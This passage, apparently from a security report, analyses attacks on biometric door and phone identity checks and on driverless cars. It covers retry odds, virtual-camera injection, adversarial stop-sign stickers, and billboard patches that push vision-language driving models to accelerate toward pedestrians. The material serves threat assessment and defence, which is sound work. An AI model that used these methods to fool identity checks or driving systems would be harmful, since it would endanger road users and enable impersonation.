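An attacker who can try again has a better chance than the published rates suggest. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the median error rate of 2% for screens and printouts, an attacker has a 5.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, an 18.3% chance in ten, and an even chance in 35. At Idemia's error rate of 3.3%, which met the DHS threshold, the chance in ten tries would be 28.5%.

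Certification limits also look weaker when an attacker can try more than once. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, introduced two certification levels in 2021 that allowed 15% and 7% of attacks to succeed, according to the change log in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). At those rates, an attacker who made three independent tries would succeed at least once 39% and 20% of the time. The group has since revised its levels.

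Real attempts are seldom independent. A rate of 2% could mean that every photograph has a 2% chance each time, or that one photograph in fifty always works and the rest never do. In the second case, showing the same photograph ten times is no better than showing it once, but trying ten different ones succeeds 20% of the time. Once the attacker finds one that works, they can keep using it, perhaps also at other doors with the same software. Most products probably fall between these extremes, and a single published rate doesn't show where.

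The calculation also assumes that the object resembles an employee closely enough to pass the face match. A photograph usually will, but a cheap mask may not, so the true chance of entry with a mask can be lower than the chance calculated from the attack detection rate.

### Lockouts, guards and extra sensors

One remedy is to limit the number of tries. If employees use badges, the system can block a badge after three failures and call the guard. Without badges, the system can't identify whom to block. It could lock the door for everyone, but then anyone with a photograph could keep the staff out.

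Locking people out after three failures causes little disruption only if genuine users rarely fail, which again depends on good pictures. If failures are independent and occur at a rate of 3%, the probability that an employee fails three times in a row is 0.03³, or 0.0027%. With 2,000 arrivals a day, that is about one false lockout every 18 or 19 days. At the kiosk's median rate of 13.17%, there would be four or five a day. Actual numbers would be higher, because whatever caused the first failure, such as a bandage, will probably cause the next two as well.

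A lockout that resets every night gives a patient attacker three new tries each day. If those tries are independent and 2% of attacks pass, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting in within 12 days. The system should therefore record failures across days and badges, and someone has to review the records.

A guard can also notice things the camera misses. If someone holds a tablet showing a face in front of their own, the software detects a well-lit face in the middle of the frame, but the guard can see the tablet. The guard doesn't need expertise in machine learning but does need to watch the entrance instead of a row of screens. A carefully made silicone mask or an odd pair of glasses might still get past the guard.

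Because the company chooses the hardware, it can add a depth camera, which distinguishes a flat photograph from a head. If the two detectors each accept 2% of attacks and fail independently, both accept 0.04% of attacks, and an attacker who tries ten times gets in about 0.4% of the time. But a mask has the depth of a real face, so an attacker who wears one may only have to fool the first detector. If each detector also rejects 3% of genuine users, and a user has to pass both, the system will reject up to 6% of them.

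If the door also requires a badge, a photograph of an employee isn't enough to open it. An intruder has to steal a badge and then impersonate its owner, who may report the loss. With badges, the system also makes one comparison instead of 500. For most companies, adding badges is probably a better first step than installing a more elaborate camera.

### From the door to the phone

Many banks and public agencies now check a person's face through the person's own phone. The user photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the software compares the two. The pictures look much like those taken at the door, but the operator has far less control.

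Howard and colleagues estimate that results vary almost as much between phone models as between vendors. An app is harder to test thoroughly than a company's own door camera because it has to work on thousands of phone models with different cameras and image processing. Users also take selfies at night or in poorly lit rooms, where eight of the nine systems in that study rejected too many people.

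A user has to pass several such steps to complete the check, so errors accumulate. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) summarises a DHS evaluation of 3,024 combinations of attack detection, face recognition and document validation. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and convenience. Three independent steps that each accept 77% of genuine users would together accept about the same share as the median combination. SAIC recommends regular independent testing. Its laboratory took part in this research and it has an interest in selling such testing, but the spread of results supports the advice.

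Identity documents are a particular weakness. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that none of seven document validation systems was robust. One met the security target and another met the convenience goal. If a fraudster's forged licence carries their own photograph, they can show the camera their own live face, and attack detection and face recognition will both work correctly but still approve the wrong person. The company door avoids this problem if someone checks each employee's identity in person at enrolment.

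Retries are also harder to limit. Nobody watches the user, who can practise at home indefinitely. A lockout after three failures hardly matters to a criminal who has the personal details and photographs of 1,000 people. One attempt per person, each with a 2% chance of passing, would produce about 20 successes if there were no other checks, whereas making 1,000 attempts at a company door would require the attacker to turn up 1,000 times.

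The largest change is that the user, not the operator, controls the channel between the camera and the software. On a phone or computer, an attacker can use virtual camera software, which presents a video to other programs as if it came from a real camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions of this injection attack. In one, the attacker supplies a prepared picture or video of the legitimate user. In the other, a real camera films the attacker, and software replaces the attacker's face with the legitimate user's in real time.

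The second version can defeat a request to turn the head, because the impostor turns their own head and the false face moves with it. An injected video also lacks the paper edges and screen reflections that would reveal a photograph or phone held up to a camera. Identy.io accepted no attacks in the DHS test, but that test used objects shown to a camera, so the result is not evidence about injection. The company says that checking pictures after capture is no longer enough and that the app has to protect the capture process.

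Inspecting the video for signs of manipulation has become harder. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, compare a low-resolution face swap with visible glitches, made with 2019 technology, to one from 2025, and call today's face swaps "nearly flawless". They look for a less visible sign, which is how much the face varies over the length of the video. In a face swap, this variation can be unusually large or small compared with that of a natural face. The method needs a video, so a single selfie would not be enough. An attacker who knows about it could also try to make the variation look natural.

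Another approach is to check where the video came from. *Virtual camera detection* reports a method that effectively detects injection through virtual camera software. This covers a common tool, but not an attacker who tampers with the phone in some other way. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes using the way a person takes a selfie as additional evidence. For example, a prepared video will not normally match the small movements of the phone in the user's hand. This evidence is useful only while the attacker can't falsify it along with the video.

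Much less is known about how often criminals use injection than about how it works. Identy.io calls it a fast-growing threat, but its announcement gives no figures, and the company sells protection against it. Operators can count only the attacks they detect, and they may not publish the details. After hackers targeted Login.gov, the US government's login service, the agency in charge concealed the attackers' identities and methods in the documents it released, according to Biometric Update's *Hacks cause Login.gov to advance digital ID verification through remote proofing*.

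The agency nevertheless concluded that relying on a single method of identity verification leaves the service exposed, and it decided to add a second. But a second check adds little if it relies on video from the same compromised phone. A letter to a known address or a visit to an office avoids that weakness but loses the convenience that made the phone attractive.

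## Road driving: rare events, bad weather and altered signs

On the road, many of the most dangerous inputs come from people doing their jobs, whereas at a company door they come from people who want to get in. Two failures of Waymo's driverless taxis in November 2026 involved neither an attacker nor an altered sign. On 5 November, three of the taxis drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. A day later in San Francisco, Highway Patrol cars were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly ahead of other vehicles to hold them back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that a Waymo tried to overtake the patrol cars and drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

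### Closed lanes and hand signals

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that this was the second such pause of the year. Similar incidents in May had led to corrective measures, and freeway rides had returned gradually from late July. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall issued after cars drove past ramp-closure signs.

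The November recall covers all 4,488 cars in the fleet. Waymo reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. The fleet gives more than half a million rides a week, so there was roughly one incident for every 260,000 rides. The rate per freeway ride must be higher, because many rides never use a freeway.

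The incidents also came in clusters. Three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, and three more incidents followed on a single day. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so errors across a fleet, like errors on successive frames from one camera, are not independent.

In ISO 21448's terms, closed lanes had been a known unsafe situation since at least May, and the first remedy did not make them safe. One reason may be that closures vary in appearance. Crews mark them with varying combinations of cones, signs, trucks and lights, and may move everything the next night. The software can detect every cone correctly and still fail to infer that together they close the lane. A stored map doesn't help, because it still shows the lane as open. Roadworks are common, so this is mostly a problem of range and drift rather than rarity.

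Waymo's second recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would remember the directions while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, but it was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recalls.

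This kind of fix can increase the car's exposure to attack. The more readily a car obeys hand signals, the more easily a stranger in a reflective vest could direct it. The developer therefore has to decide how much evidence of authority the car should require, and a strict rule will sometimes make it ignore a real officer.

An update can also fail to fix the problem it was meant for. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining nearly 3,000 Waymo cars that may pass stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed a remedy, according to Claims Journal.

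### What the crash figures cover

Waymo's cars nevertheless have a much better crash record than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% fewer. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death.

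The figure for serious crashes is based on only about three events, where human drivers would have had about 58. If such crashes happen at random, three observed events are compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8. The reduction is therefore large, but it could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The 82% figure depends partly on an adjustment for unreported crashes. Many human drivers don't report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of them and raises the human rate to compensate. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Some adjustment is reasonable, because Waymo has to report even slight collisions, but the share of crashes that go unreported may differ between cities.

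The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million Waymo miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The table shows the institute's results for each city beside Waymo's own. The institute's city results come from Benzinga and from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

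| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | Insurance Institute: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | Higher than human drivers |

The two comparisons agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco or Austin. Both could be right, because they count different crashes in different years. A car that often has minor collisions in dense traffic but rarely hurts anyone would do well in the first column and less well in the second. Waymo may also have improved since 2024. Any percentage given for the software's safety therefore applies only to a particular city, period and kind of crash.

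These figures are of little use for assessing the November failures. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and the incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions, so they would not count as crashes. A car could enter a construction zone eleven times without raising its crash rate and still hit a worker the twelfth time. The regulator's concern about freeways is therefore compatible with Waymo's low crash rate.

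The record also comes from a particular operational design domain, since the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions. Many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions of the system that are no longer in use.

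### Fog, wet roads and the distance needed to stop

Bad weather makes objects harder to detect just when the car needs to detect them sooner. Fog scatters light, so a distant object loses contrast with its background. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, the share left at a distance d is

0.05^(d/V)

When visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 25 metres away keeps 47% of their contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. Preprocessing can increase the contrast, but it also amplifies the noise in the image.

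How far ahead the car has to see depends on its stopping distance:

s = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the time before the brakes act and a the deceleration. Suppose t is half a second and a is 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one. The table shows how much contrast a pedestrian at the stopping distance would have in fog with 100 metres of visibility.

| Speed and road | Stopping distance | Contrast left at that distance |
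|---|---|---|
| 39 mph, dry | 30 m | 40% |
| 39 mph, wet | 47 m | 25% |
| 20 mph, wet | 14 m | 65% |

Slowing from 39 to 20 mph on the wet road more than doubles the contrast available when the car has to decide, with no change to its model. A car's robustness to weather therefore depends partly on its speed. A developer can require a lower speed in fog instead of a better detector, provided the car can detect fog and the traffic behind it slows down too.

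The calculation treats fog as uniform and considers only the camera, not the radar, which fog affects much less. Unlike uniform fog, a raindrop or dirt on the lens can completely hide one small area while the rest of the picture stays sharp, so averaging image quality over the whole frame would miss the damage. Darkness adds extreme differences in brightness, and the two remedies, merged exposures and thermal cameras, have the weaknesses described in the discussion of preprocessing.

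### A fallback that has to notice the problem

When the door's software wrongly refuses an employee, the employee notices and calls the guard, even if the software has not detected the error. A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to do this. Waymo's remote staff can help a car that runs into difficulty, as Reimer points out, but a car that misclassifies a closed lane as open may not request help.

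Even a car that notices may have no good option. If it stops in the closed lane, it may block a truck or stand among the workers. If it moves back into traffic, it has to cross a line of cones at low speed while other vehicles pass at full speed. The right choice depends on the scene the car has just misread.

As an interim remedy, Waymo took its whole fleet off the freeways. Rivers compares this with Waymo's response to a recall over flooding earlier in the year. In both cases, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, which is a fallback for the fleet rather than for a single car. The freeway restriction works even if a car can't detect the dangerous situation, as long as it can identify freeways. But Waymo imposed it after at least eleven incidents, and passengers lost a service that presumably worked on most trips.

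### Stickers on a stop sign

Researchers have studied deliberate changes to the road far more than closed lanes. In the best-known early work, Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that printed stickers on a stop sign could make an object detector miss it. The attack used a physical sign in front of a camera, so it didn't depend on editing image files. Newspapers and technology sites had reported on this line of research since 2017, often with headlines about confusing self-driving cars.

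Eykholt and colleagues tested research models, not cars on sale. An attacker usually can't inspect a real car's model, so they have to design stickers against a public model and rely on them transferring to the car's. Three groups showed such transfer with physical stickers that hide signs from the model: Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues in 2019, and Jia and colleagues in 2022. Their average success rates against other models were 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% respectively, or 51.6% overall. Only Jia and colleagues also tested a commercial vehicle, and they tested just one make of car, which they did not name.

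### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested all three methods on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They drove the cars past a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign on the roof of a parking structure. For each sign, they used each method to make two versions of the stickers, one against a detector from the YOLO family and one against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

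Not every car reads both signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model. The researchers tried each combination three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it (before passing a stop sign, or while passing a speed limit sign). All four cars recognized the unaltered signs every time.

| Car and sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Car remembers a detected sign |
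|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect in any run. In the other two, they hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. One successful set of stickers used Eykholt's method and Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao's method and YOLO. With the two public models swapped, neither method worked on this car. Jia's method, which had the highest success rate in the earlier research, failed in all ten of its combinations.

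The results suggest that an attacker who picks a car and a sticker at random will probably fail. But someone who wants to fool Car 2 and can rent one can try six sets of stickers in an afternoon and find two that work every time. Anyone who owns the same model is then vulnerable to those stickers too.

The comparison between 6.67% and 51.6% is also indirect, because the earlier papers mostly counted individual camera frames in which a research model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives. Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any one combination, since a sticker that worked on 63% of drives would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that the car has many chances to detect the sign on each drive and that they saw no variation between runs, so a few more attempts would probably have changed little.

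They estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it counts every car from the brands they might have tested, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. They also ran all the tests on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. The low speed matters because of something they discovered during the tests.

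### Signs that the car remembers

To find out why the stickers failed so often, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars kept the sign's type and position in memory until they had passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking usually discards an object within three seconds.

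Suppose the car has m separate moments at which it could detect and store the sign. If an attack that hides the sign succeeds at moment i with probability p_i, and the moments are independent, the chance that the car never stores the sign is

p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m

An attack that makes a false sign appear needs only one success. If it succeeds at moment i with probability q_i, its overall chance is

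1 − (1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) × … × (1 − q_m)

The table compares a very good hiding attack with a very poor faking attack.

| Moments | Hides a sign, 90% success at each moment | Fakes a sign, 10% success at each moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

A faster car has fewer moments before it reaches the sign. Wang and colleagues found that one second is enough for the car to store a sign. If each moment lasts one second and the car first sees the sign from 50 metres away, it has about 22 moments at 5 mph but fewer than four at 30 mph. The rooftop test may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be at normal speed. But if the car needs only a tenth of a second to store a sign, it has about 37 moments at 30 mph, and even the 90% attack would succeed only 2% of the time.

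Real moments aren't independent, because a sticker that fools the model from 28 metres will probably fool it from 27 as well. This makes hiding easier and faking harder than in the table. Hiding depends mostly on whether the sticker fails at any distance. Wang and colleagues measured this outdoors with printed stickers and research detectors whose parameters the attacker knew.

| Distance to the sign | Eykholt's method | Zhao's method | Jia's method |
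|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average of all distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimated success if the car has a memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The last row averages over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. With a memory, two of the three attacks nearly stop working, even though each hides the sign in about half of all frames.

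For stop signs, this estimate is too reassuring. Eykholt's stickers hid the sign almost completely beyond 20 metres and failed reliably only within 15 metres. A car at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, even if it brakes instantly. If it first recognizes the sign 8 metres away, it will store the sign, display it and drive past it. The attack then counts as a failure, although the car did not stop in time. A better measure would be whether the car recognizes the sign early enough to obey it.

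Memory also explains at most part of the rooftop results. Car 2, the only car that any sticker fooled, had memory, while Car 1 resisted every sticker without it. The commercial detectors probably differ from the public models in other ways that matter, and Wang and colleagues present memory only as one potential major factor.

False signs deserve more attention than they have received. Zhao and colleagues proposed a hiding attack and a faking attack. When the attacker knew the model, hiding worked about three times as often as faking in individual frames. That order reversed once Wang and colleagues took memory into account, with estimated success rates of 87.6% for faking and 45.1% for hiding. Against models the attacker did not know, the estimates were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding.

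A defence has to meet a higher standard to prevent fake signs than to prevent hidden ones. Suppose it lowers an attack's success from 80% to 20% at each of five independent moments. The chance of hiding a sign all five times falls from 33% to 0.03%, but the chance of faking one at least once falls only from almost 100% to 67%. The developer could make the car store a sign only after several detections in a row. That would stop many false signs, but would also delay the recognition of real ones and so help an attacker who wants to hide them.

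A map can also reduce a car's reliance on the signs it detects. Wang and colleagues put up their signs temporarily on a roof, so no map could have included them. A driverless taxi on mapped roads could stop at a recorded stop sign even if stickers hid it completely, and could give less weight to a sign that is missing from the map. But a construction crew's temporary signs are missing from the map too. If the car gives unmapped signs too little weight, it will obey fewer forgeries but drive into more closed roads.

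### From a wrong output to a wrong movement

A wrong output from the model may not change how the car moves. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested this in CARLA, an open-source simulator that supplies artificial sensor data to driving software and moves a virtual car as the software directs. They attacked NEAT, TCP and Rails, three complete driving programs from a public competition, without changing the programs' code. As far as the researchers know, no deployed car uses any of the three.

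The attacker in these tests knew the parameters of the camera model but nothing about the rest of the program, and could place a printed patch on a road, sign or building. One type of patch was meant to stop the car, and another to steer it out of its lane. Patches that stopped the car often worked across programs. To steer the car, a patch had to fool the model and then get past the software that processes the model's output.

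Two parts of that software can override the model. NEAT, for example, predicts a series of points that the car should drive through, and a controller converts them into steering and throttle. The controller uses past errors as well as the current one, so a brief false prediction may have little effect. NEAT and TCP also compare the predicted path with the direction of the next GPS point on the planned route. If the two directions differ too much, the program ignores the model and steers toward the GPS point.

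This rule takes almost no computing time and doesn't require detecting an attack. However, Wong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such rules can cause errors when nobody is attacking. For example, the rule could cause an error at a closed lane, where the car has to leave its planned route and the next GPS point may lie beyond the cones.

It makes sense that stopping attacks carry over more easily, because designers want a car to brake if any part of the system detects a danger, and a rule that overrides braking could kill someone. An attacker who only wants the car to stop can exploit this caution. Such an attack mainly affects availability, but it can also cause injuries if the driver behind doesn't react in time. Rear-end collisions already account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

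### Patches on bus shelters and billboards

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words, for example by describing the scene and recommending an action. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, again in the CARLA simulator. Their attacker could submit pictures to a model and read its answers but could not see its parameters.

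In one scenario, the car approached a pedestrian on a crosswalk at 30 km/h, and the attacker had placed a patch on the advertising panel of a bus shelter to make the model recommend accelerating or keeping the same speed. In the other, the car drove along a highway at 85 km/h, and the attacker had placed a patch on a billboard to make it turn right, into a concrete barrier. The patch came into view about 30 metres ahead in the first scenario and 80 metres ahead in the second, so each had about three and a half seconds to work. The attacker did not touch the road, a traffic sign or the pedestrian in either case.

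Patches made for one model kept between 73% and 91% of their effect when used on the others. This transfer rate is a patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. A patch that worked in 80% of trials on its own model and 64% on another would have a transfer rate of 80%.

A patch pushed the model it was made for toward the attacker's intended answer in 78.5% to 89.1% of frames, and pushed other models toward it in 64.7% to 79.4%. A safety check that waits for an error to pass, or takes a majority vote over recent frames, would therefore often fail. Models with related image encoders, the part that turns a picture into numbers, were especially likely to share weaknesses.

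This looks like the opposite of the rooftop result, where stickers rarely transferred. The difference may be real, since many vision-language models build on the same few public image encoders, while carmakers train their own detectors. But the simulator study also favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues had to fool finished products in real sunlight, whereas Fernandez and colleagues attacked open-source models that received images from one simulated camera.

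A car with more sensors would be harder to attack. A printed panel on a bus shelter doesn't change the distance a lidar measures to a pedestrian on the crosswalk, so a separate rule could keep the car from accelerating toward that pedestrian, whatever the language model recommends. The highway patch is harder to counter this way, because a turn toward a barrier looks much like the start of an ordinary exit until the car is close to the barrier.

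## Assessing the threat in a given environment

A road has fog, moving roadworks and strangers with stickers, so it may seem obvious that a car faces a greater threat than a door. The usual argument goes like this:

1. An uncertain environment produces a wider range of inputs.
2. A wider range of inputs contains more errors that an attacker can exploit.
3. More people can reach the sensor.
4. The threat is therefore greater, and the system needs a stronger defence.

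"Threat" here means both how likely someone is to attack successfully and how much harm the attack would do. Each step of the argument is partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

### From uncertainty to threat

The claim about the range of inputs is true almost by definition, but it applies to inputs that the environment supplies, not to those that intruders bring to the company door.

The claim about exploitable errors is also partly true. A car that meets more kinds of scene will misread more of them, and an attacker can reuse a mistake that the car first made without being attacked. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest version, in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes the model gets an ordinary input wrong. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in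 Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) treats a car's weakness on unfamiliar objects as a security problem as well as a safety problem, because someone could deliberately put such an object in front of the car.

An attacker needs an error that occurs at the right moment, and changing conditions make that harder to arrange. Changes in light, angle and motion blur weaken physical attacks, according to *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 EU report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues. Attackers can search for a pattern that works under many simulated conditions, but such a pattern is harder to find. Suppose 100 sticker designs can fool a car, each in 5% of conditions, while a single pattern fools a door in 95%. The car has a hundred times as many exploitable errors, yet an attacker who has to choose a design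 in advance is much more likely to succeed at the door.

An environment with little uncertainty can still give attackers easy access. Identity checks on users' phones, for example, receive orderly pictures, but anyone can attack them. Attackers can also work away from the place where the system operates. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of attacker on a car's electronics: the owner, a workshop, a stranger with minutes or hours at someone else's car, a remote attacker, and an analyst who buys a unit of the same type and studies it in a laboratory. The analyst never needs to go near the victim's car and has unlimited time. Similarly, even if a guard protects the face recognition terminal at a company entrance, an intruder can buy an identical terminal and practise on it at home.

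A system that more people can reach does not necessarily face more people who want to attack it. Suppose 50,000 people pass a stop sign each day and one in ten million would alter it, while 200 outsiders pass the company door and one in 10,000 would try to get in. A willing attacker then passes the sign once in 200 days and the door once in 50. These numbers are invented, but the difference in motive is plausible because an intruder may find something to steal, whereas someone who makes a stranger's car run a stop sign usually gains nothing.

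The harm from an attack depends partly on how far it spreads. Dede and colleagues rate this "cascade effect" as low for an altered sign, which affects only the cars that pass it, and high for a malicious software update, which could reach a whole fleet. They rate it as medium when an attacker misleads the manufacturer into training the cars wrongly. In this scenario, cars stop at fake signs that read "SHOP", staff correct the apparent mistake, and the whole fleet ignores such signs after the next update. The attacker can then alter a real stop sign to read "SHOP".

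A flaw in a model can be widespread even if each attack is local. Cars or doors that run the same software share the flaw, but an attacker still has to place a sticker at each junction or visit each door.

Uncertainty makes ordinary errors more frequent, but it does not determine how great the threat is. Even where the threat is great, a more robust model may be the wrong defence, because the attacker may have an easier option than fooling it.

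### The cheapest route

Berghoff and colleagues assess attacks by four criteria: the attacker's goal, the knowledge required, the resources needed to succeed and the available defences. The goal includes what the attacker ultimately wants and whether they need a specific error or any error will do.

The difficulty of an attack depends on how much the attacker has to manipulate, how much of the work a computer can do, whether the attacker has to be present, and whether the attack has to work outside a laboratory. A phone identity check is therefore usually easier to attack than one at a company door. Defences also have drawbacks, and Berghoff and colleagues warn that those that fail against adaptive attacks may give a false sense of security.

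A reasonable attacker will probably choose an easier method if it achieves the same goal, even if it has nothing to do with the model. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument in detail. They examined research on defences against small changes to images and asked whether a motivated attacker would use such changes at all. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the designers of a driverless car have to deal with missing signs anyway.

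Gilmer and colleagues expect an intruder at an entrance watched by both a guard and a camera to choose a high-quality disguise, which can fool both, over printed glasses, which fool only the camera. They also looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only by making a change invisible to people, but found no compelling example.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed how a defence can leave an easier attack open. They tested a model that reads handwritten digits and had the best known defence against small changes to each pixel. Their attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. Without any knowledge of the model's internals, they needed a median of six tries to find a line that caused an error, although a person could still read the digit.

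By the same reasoning, a company should spend its money on blocking the cheapest attack first. Suppose an intruder can follow an employee through the door for nothing, hold up a photograph for $5, have a mask made for $1,000, or compute a pattern for a pair of glasses for $5,000. If the company makes its model resistant to the glasses, the cheapest way in still costs nothing. A turnstile that admits one person at a time raises the minimum to $5, and adding software that detects photographs then raises it to $1,000.

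According to Breier and Hou, one attack route dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity or equipment. Knocking down a road sign is easier than designing a sticker that makes software misread it, but it may not cause the same damage. Drivers will soon report a missing sign, while a sticker that doesn't confuse them may stay up for weeks and affect only one make of car. The sticker may therefore be worth the extra effort to someone who wants to harm a particular company.

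The easiest attack also changes when someone blocks it. Berghoff and colleagues point out that attackers will then reconsider their options and may turn to attacks on the model that they had previously dismissed. Breier and Hou therefore ask whether the operator or manufacturer can remove the easier route. In one of their examples, a debugging port left open on a car's control unit exposes a secret key that an attacker could otherwise recover by measuring the chip's power consumption. The manufacturer has to close the port first, and then measuring power consumption may become the easiest attack.

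An attacker can disrupt a chip in a car so that its control unit keeps restarting. The attacker could achieve the same result by flooding the car's internal network with messages, which the network's design allows. Protecting the chip against disruption would therefore gain nothing unless the network also changed.

The company door is like the debugging port. Once the company has installed a turnstile and good attack detection, computed patterns become more attractive to attackers. Gilmer and colleagues' argument therefore shows why a company should deal with simple attacks first, but not that it can ignore attacks on the model forever.

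### Rating feasibility and impact

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, provides a more formal procedure. Analysts list what needs protection, what damage could occur and which routes an attacker could take. They then rate the feasibility of each route and combine that rating with the impact of the damage.

The standard does not require a particular rating method but gives three examples. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, assigns points for five factors. Kühr and colleagues used it to assess attacks on a car's image processing. Breier and Hou list the standard's example values.

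| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

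More points mean a harder attack. Feasibility is high for totals up to 13, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24 and very low from 25. If several routes lead to the same damage, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest one, which fits the argument that attackers take the easiest route.

Analysts rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A matrix then gives a risk value from 1 to 5. The table shows the standard's example matrix without the row for negligible impact.

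| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

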